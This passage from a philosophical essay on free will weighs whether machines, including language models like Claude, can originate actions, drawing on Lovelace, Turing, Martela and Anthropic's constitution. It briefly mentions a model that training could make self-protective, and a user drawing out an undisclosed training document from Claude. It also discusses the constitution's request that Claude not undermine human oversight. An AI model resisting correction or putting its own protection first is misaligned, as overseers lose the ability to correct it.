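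In another experiment, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (*Collective action or individual choice*, 2021) let flies choose between a bright and a dark arm of a maze. About 70 per cent chose the bright one. The researchers concluded that lasting differences between flies and spontaneity both contribute to the choice. A fly that chooses different arms on different trials looks a little like van Inwagen's Alice, which is another reason to doubt that we can learn much about free will from a mixed record.

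### Whether the parts already do all the causing

The flies' turns started inside them, but that could mean only that some of their neurons started the turns. The British philosopher Helen Steward argues in *Action as Downward Causation* (2017) that when an animal acts, the whole animal causes changes in its parts. Someone who traced the causes of every cell's behaviour as the nurse signed her resignation letter might explain what each cell did and still find it a coincidence that millions of cells together produced a signature. Steward's explanation, roughly, is that the cells' behaviour produced a signature because the nurse was signing her name.

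Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, asked why the parts can't "do all the work". His *exclusion argument* can be put like this:

1. The nurse's decision could not have been different unless something in her brain had been different.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. So the movement of her hand has a sufficient cause in the physical events in her brain.
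4. Unless the movement had two complete causes, as a man's death does when two marksmen hit him at once, her decision had nothing left to do.

Durandus reasoned similarly about God and the fire. The second premise is the causal closure of the physical world, which is unrelated to closure of constraints.

Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, reply that parts that are related to one another have properties they lack separately, and that these properties give the whole causal powers of its own. A pile of bricks won't keep the rain out, but the same bricks arranged as a roof will. Kim can accept this and count the arrangement as a fact about the parts. O'Connor and Morales need something stronger, a power that even the parts and their arrangement together don't explain.

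*Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* replies instead that the present state of every particle in the nurse's body can't determine her future actions, because she will respond to information that hasn't reached her yet. This is true, but Kim only has to include the particles that will bring her the information. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) appeals to the way causes in an organism run from the whole down to the smallest parts and back up. To answer Kim, it would have to show that the downward part of this loop does something the particles wouldn't do anyway.

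Potter and Mitchell's best reply uses their sixth criterion. A typical neuron fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, and their exact timing often makes no difference. The neuron would still have fired if one signal had come a thousandth of a second later, but not if far fewer signals had come. So the number of signals seems a better candidate for the cause of the firing than the exact state of every molecule.

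This is a good account of which facts to mention in an explanation. But a vending machine also ignores most details of a coin and responds to its size and weight, so the point doesn't show that organisms have a special kind of causal power. Nor does it show that the molecules were insufficient. To show that, Potter and Mitchell use their fifth criterion, arguing that quantum physics gives only probabilities for what the smallest parts will do. They acknowledge that physicists interpret this in very different ways. Even if the smallest parts do leave the outcome open, something else must make it true that the nurse, and not chance, settles the outcome.

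But Kim's argument may prove too much. Potter and Mitchell observe that if we take causal power away from psychological states and give it to neurons, it is hard not to pass it on to atoms, and then to whatever atoms are made of. In that case, hearts wouldn't pump blood either. It is more sensible to say that a heart's pumping consists in what its cells do together, so the heart and its cells aren't competing causes. The nurse's deciding could likewise consist in what her neurons do together. That lets her be a real cause of her resignation, as Aquinas thought a secondary cause could be, but it doesn't make her an unmoved mover, because her neurons' activity had causes too.

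### Sapolsky's missing neuron

In *Determined* (2023), the American neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky traces those causes back from the brain activity just before an act to the hormones of the past few hours, the stresses of the past few months, adolescence, childhood, the womb, the genes and the culture of a person's ancestors. He finds no gap where a free choice could occur. He challenges believers in free will to show him a neuron whose activity was independent of all this history, and he concludes that nobody deserves praise or blame.

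Sapolsky would not find the flies convincing, since he argues, rightly it seems, that unpredictable behaviour can still be determined. He also seems right to reject the appeal to emergence. A colony of ants can do things that no single ant can, but its ants still follow the same simple rules.

Sapolsky's challenge is less fair, because Mitchell doesn't accept that a free decision would have to be independent of a person's history. He thinks a person needs a history to have any reasons at all. A neuron that ignored everything the nurse had ever learned and felt would only interfere with her decisions. Mitchell also distinguishes being influenced by the past from being determined by it. Much of the evidence concerns averages, such as how much more often people with harsh childhoods commit crimes, but step 2 requires that all the influences together leave only one outcome. Sapolsky can say that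 each new discovery makes this more likely, but nobody has yet predicted a decision like the nurse's from a complete list of influences, and that list would have to include her own reasoning.

Potter argues that modern physics doesn't support the claim that the past determines our choices. He has developed a model of deliberation in which an agent could physically take more than one action and has enough control over which one she takes that the choice isn't luck. This is a biological version of Reid's claim in which the power doesn't come from God. Like Reid's, it has to answer the luck objection.

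Sapolsky compares dangerous people to cars with faulty brakes. We keep such a car off the road, but we don't hate it or think it deserves to suffer. The comparison is a good argument against revenge, but a car can't repair its own brakes, whereas the nurse noticed that she was timid and made herself braver. Sapolsky would answer that she was lucky to have the persistence to do it, and self-maintenance doesn't refute him. Still, she differs from the car in another way, because a friend could have persuaded her to start sooner.

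## Lovelace's engine: whether a machine can originate anything

People give computers reasons and instructions in plain English, and some computers respond with work that their makers never planned. The best-known argument that a computer still originates nothing comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, who made it in 1843, before the first working computer existed.

### The warning in Note G

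Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. It would have taken its instructions from punched cards. She translated an article about it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added seven notes of her own, published with the translation as *Notes by the Translator*.

The last of them, Note G, begins by warning readers against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. Lovelace writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow a mathematical analysis, but it can't anticipate mathematical truths. It is meant to help people use what they already know.

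Elsewhere in the notes, Lovelace suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work with. She also expected mathematicians to see their subject in a new light once they had rearranged it to suit the engine. So she could allow that the engine might produce a tune nobody had heard before, but she held that the tune would come from the people who had worked out how to order the engine to produce it.

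This is close to the argument from production. The engine's results follow from its design and its cards, which both come from outside. But Lovelace also says that we *know how* to order what the engine does, and the argument doesn't need that. It applies to the nurse even though her parents had no idea how to produce a woman who would leave a good job at thirty.

### Surprise and originality

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing whether an interrogator could tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. He first wondered whether people do any better than the engine, since a person's original work may have grown out of what a teacher taught them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that biology and genes may constrain people just as programs constrain computers. This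 is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Lovelace's point separates machines from people. But someone who accepts the argument from production can agree with Turing and conclude that neither people nor machines originate anything.

Turing then took the objection to mean that machines can never surprise us, and replied that they often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry. Still, he thought people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A designer can know every rule in a machine without knowing what it will do.

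Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, points out that Lovelace never mentions surprise. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a brilliant friend's proof of an original theorem may surprise nobody. So being able to surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to originate.

Her main example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016 it made a move, now famous as "move 37", whose value no expert had anticipated and which forced experts to rethink the game. Delacroix says that the experts, not AlphaGo, originated something, when they saw which assumptions the move called into question. In her terms, AlphaGo had *operational autonomy*, like a pupil who has mastered long division, but not *creative autonomy*, the ability to question and change the rules one has been given. She thinks that originating something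 also requires understanding what other people expect and challenging it in a way they can follow.

Delacroix is right about surprise, but her verdict on AlphaGo is harder to accept. She says the move was merely one of those the rules allowed, but the same is true of every brilliant move by a human champion. If a champion had played it, nobody would have credited the commentators. She could answer that the champion would have been trying to overturn what other players believed. That is a real difference, but only in the player's intention.

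Being the origin of an action also doesn't depend on originality. The nurse's resignation wasn't original, since thousands of people have left other jobs to go into nursing and her letter probably looked like theirs, but it was still her act if anything was. So a machine that was original in Delacroix's demanding sense could still have its ultimate source outside itself, like anything else that somebody made.

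### The child machine

Turing also answered that people could teach a machine instead of giving it complete instructions. He compared putting an idea into an ordinary machine to striking a piano string, which sounds briefly and goes quiet. A small atomic pile behaves similarly when a neutron enters it. But if the pile is large enough, one neutron can set off a reaction that keeps growing, and Turing asked whether a machine could respond to an idea by producing more and more ideas.

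He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. If so, the machine would later do things that we do not know how to order it to do, because a teacher does not decide what a pupil makes of a lesson.

Both comparisons count against giving a teacher all the credit. Most of the energy the pile releases comes from its uranium, not from the neutron that starts the reaction. But someone had to put the uranium there, and someone would have to give a child machine its ability to learn. Aristotle's appeal to practice had the same limit.

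### A test that the designer has to fail

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complain that Turing's test rewards programmers for tricking people. They propose another, which a machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. The machine produces some output.
2. The output is not a fluke caused by faulty hardware, and the machine can repeat the processes that led to it.
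3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the machine produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord had helped build Brutus.1, an example of the kind of machine the test is meant to exclude. It could write a new story of betrayal in a university every few seconds. According to Brown Alumni Magazine (2007), one of its stories fooled a British book agent in an informal newspaper experiment, but Bringsjord thought the program exposed the limits of computers. Although a story might surprise a reader, the program's developers could say where it came from.

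The third condition excludes the results that surprised Turing because of his hurried calculations, since he could explain them once he had corrected his arithmetic. Marks says in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* that the condition depends on whether the programmer can explain a result afterwards, not on whether the result was unexpected.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the condition doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. Nobody can trace every step by which a long program reached its output, so if the explanation has to be complete, many dull programs will pass. If it's enough to say roughly that the machine took in information and processed it, no machine will pass, and neither will people.

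Another problem is that the test depends on what the designer knows. Suppose two companies build identical machines, but only one employs people clever enough to explain the results. Only the other company's machine would pass. Similarly, Diana could explain everything about Ernie, while the nurse's parents could explain rather little about their daughter, but this difference in knowledge doesn't show whether Ernie or the nurse originates anything.

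Bringsjord and his colleagues also suspect that origination needs more than an unexplained output. They think it may require agent causation, the power by which Chisholm's man moves his hand, and they doubt that any machine has it. One reason for doubt is that each state of a computer follows from its previous state, its program and its input, which leaves nothing for the computer as a whole to begin. Adding a randomiser wouldn't help, for the same reason it didn't help Alice.

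This is a good reason to deny that existing computers are unmoved movers. But it separates them from people only if people are unmoved movers, and nobody has shown that. Reid thought people were, and that their maker had given them this power. So on his view, having a maker doesn't by itself disqualify a computer. A human engineer, though, would have no idea how to build in such a power.

### When nobody wrote the instructions

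Turing's child machine fairly describes how companies now make *language models*, the systems behind chatbots. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers, first to make the model better at predicting text, and later to make it give the kinds of answer they want. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, and the people who train such systems can't always predict what a given lesson will teach. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, says that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. If it taught Claude always to recommend professional help to people in distress, even when this did them no good, Claude might become more concerned with protecting itself than with helping people.

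So Lovelace's phrase no longer describes the machines, but she was wrong only about what their makers know. A machine's behavior can still have a source that nobody has found. What a trained model does follows from its numbers and its input, and the numbers came from the training program, the text and some random starting values, none of which the model chose.

Training makes it harder to say that the originality "lies with us" if "us" means the designers. Much of what a model has learned came from millions of people who wrote for other purposes. The engineers who trained it may have no more claim to its best work than the nurse's parents have to hers. But step 3 only places the source outside the agent, and that source could be spread across many people.

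Lovelace also denied that the engine could anticipate truths, but this is harder to say of a trained system. Delacroix describes one that looks for possible crystals by using the equations of quantum mechanics to predict how atoms could fit together. Some of the structures it proposes might be stable enough to exist, and they could lead scientists to rethink a crystal's properties. Delacroix still says, in Lovelace's phrase, that the system only makes available what we are already acquainted with, because experts already know the equations.

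But a physicist who works out a new structure from the same equations also starts from what experts already know, and people would still say she had discovered something. If scientists make one of the proposed crystals and it matches the prediction, the machine will have reached a truth before the people who built it. Lovelace claimed that the Analytical Engine could neither anticipate truths nor originate anything. Such a result would count against extending the first claim to current machines, but not against the second.

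### Functional free will

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that some systems built around language models already have free will of a kind. To qualify, a system must act on intentions, have genuine alternatives, and control what it does. He draws on Christian List's theory of free will and on Daniel Dennett's view that we can treat something as having beliefs and goals if this lets us predict what it does.

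In ZME Science's account of Martela's conditions, a system has genuine alternatives if it can weigh several options, for example through deliberation and foresight, even if the chain of causes is unbroken. It has control if its own states or intentions cause its actions, rather than chance or outside force. Martela calls this *functional* free will because we find out whether something has it by observing its behavior.

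Martela considers two cases. Voyager is a program that plays the computer game Minecraft, using a language model to set itself tasks, plan them and learn from its failures. Spitenik is a fictional military drone with abilities like those of existing drones. Martela finds that both meet all three conditions. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we need to assume the latest AI agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

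We probably don't need to assume this much. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, without asking whether it is free. Martela could reply that Voyager chooses its goals as well as its moves. It does choose its next task, but it didn't choose its overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, which its designers gave it. The nurse didn't choose to be soft-hearted either, so this objection counts against Martela only if it also counts against human freedom.

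Ernie would pass the test easily. He had intentions, weighed his options, and poisoned his aunt because he had decided to. Anyone who thinks Diana's design made him unfree will think Martela's test is missing a condition, while a compatibilist may think Ernie lacks nothing. Functional free will is a form of the modest response to the argument from production, since it doesn't require the agent to be an ultimate source. Martela's case for it also relies on one real system and one invented drone, which meets the conditions because Martela described it that way.

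### Whether a machine acts at all

Some sceptics think Martela goes wrong at his first condition. *Machine Intentions* sets out an argument that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. A being can act only if it can form intentions, and it can form intentions only if it has a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information can supply. Machines lack this perspective, so they can't act.

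Suppose a man at a party hears that the guest in the green coat has sat on a cake. He feels sorry for the guest, then remembers that he is wearing a green coat himself. He now knows that he is the guest, which the description didn't tell him. In Baker's view, a computer could store any number of facts about the machine in the corner without ever thinking "I am that machine." If she is right, Voyager doesn't intend to build a shelter, so there is no intention whose origin needs explaining.

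A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, and not when another robot's is. That looks like a practical version of what the man at the party learned, but Baker could say that the robot only responds to a signal and has no idea of itself. The same may be true of many animals, yet Aristotle counted their acts as voluntary. So her second premise may be too strong, at least if what animals do counts as acting. Her third premise is plausible for vacuum cleaners. It is much harder to assess for language models, because they learned to use "I" from people who had a first-person perspective, and would probably use it fluently with or without one.

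Simon (2020), in *A Lack Intentionality of and Free Will in Robots*, argues that robots can't be moral agents because they make decisions only on the basis of their programming. This is Lovelace's objection again, and it has the same problem with trained systems. If "programming" covers everything that training puts into a machine, Simon has to explain why a person's genes and upbringing don't count as programming too. The sceptic can argue better from whether anything matters to the machine than from where its character came from. The nurse can be hurt, and she will have to live with the consequences of leaving her job. Her body also maintains itself, whereas people maintain the computers that run a model. It isn't obvious that anything matters to the model in this way, and if nothing does, it is odd to credit it with reasons of its own.

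### A character written down in advance

Martela's university announced his study with the headline *AI meets the conditions for having free will* and added that we need to give AI a moral compass. Anthropic is trying to do something like this for Claude. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values it wants Claude to have. During training, the model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026). Before Anthropic published the constitution, a user got one version of Claude to reproduce a document about its values that nobody had put in its instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used that document in training, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026).

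Askell and colleagues hope that training is compatible with Claude's choices being its own, and observe that everyone's character comes from somewhere. They hope Claude can have the freedom an agent has when its actions and attitudes coherently and rationally express what it is, and when it endorses them. This is a coherentist theory of autonomy, close to Frankfurt's view that a motive is one's own if one endorses it. On this theory, Claude's values can be its own even though they came from outside it.

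Under this theory, it matters whether Claude endorses its values. According to hugobowne's summary, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic showed four models the constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview began with "yes" every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 per cent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. In one answer, a model said the values felt "like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

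These answers are weak evidence, because Anthropic trained the models on the text that it then asked them about. The stronger models may have said "yes" because they understood the reasons better, or because the training worked better on them. Askell and colleagues concede that training shapes Claude's endorsement, and don't treat it as strong evidence that they got the values right. It is no better as evidence that the values are Claude's own, since training could supply the approval along with the values, as the nurse's clinic could have done. A sceptic like Baker would add that only someone with a point of view can endorse values, and that a sentence approving of some values doesn't show that anyone holds them.

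Anthropic can point out that it gives reasons. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and want Claude to understand the rules it does have and ideally agree with them. Habermas thought that upbringing differs from genetic design because parents address a child who can later answer back. As written, the constitution is more like upbringing. But a child can reject her parents' reasons, whereas training changes the judgement a model would use to reject Anthropic's. The model can answer back only if training left it able to find the reasons bad, and its agreement doesn't show whether it did.

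In one area, the constitution asks Claude to set aside its own judgement and not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, even if it is confident that it is right. By the standard applied to an army that dictates which laws a president signs, Anthropic governs Claude here rather than merely influencing it. Askell and colleagues reply that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and that a good person in Claude's position would accept the oversight. A nurse might likewise accept a rule that a colleague must check every dangerous dose, including the ones she is sure about. She can still govern herself in following the rule, because she can see the point of it. But Claude can't leave Anthropic, as she could leave the hospital if she came to think the rule was wrong.
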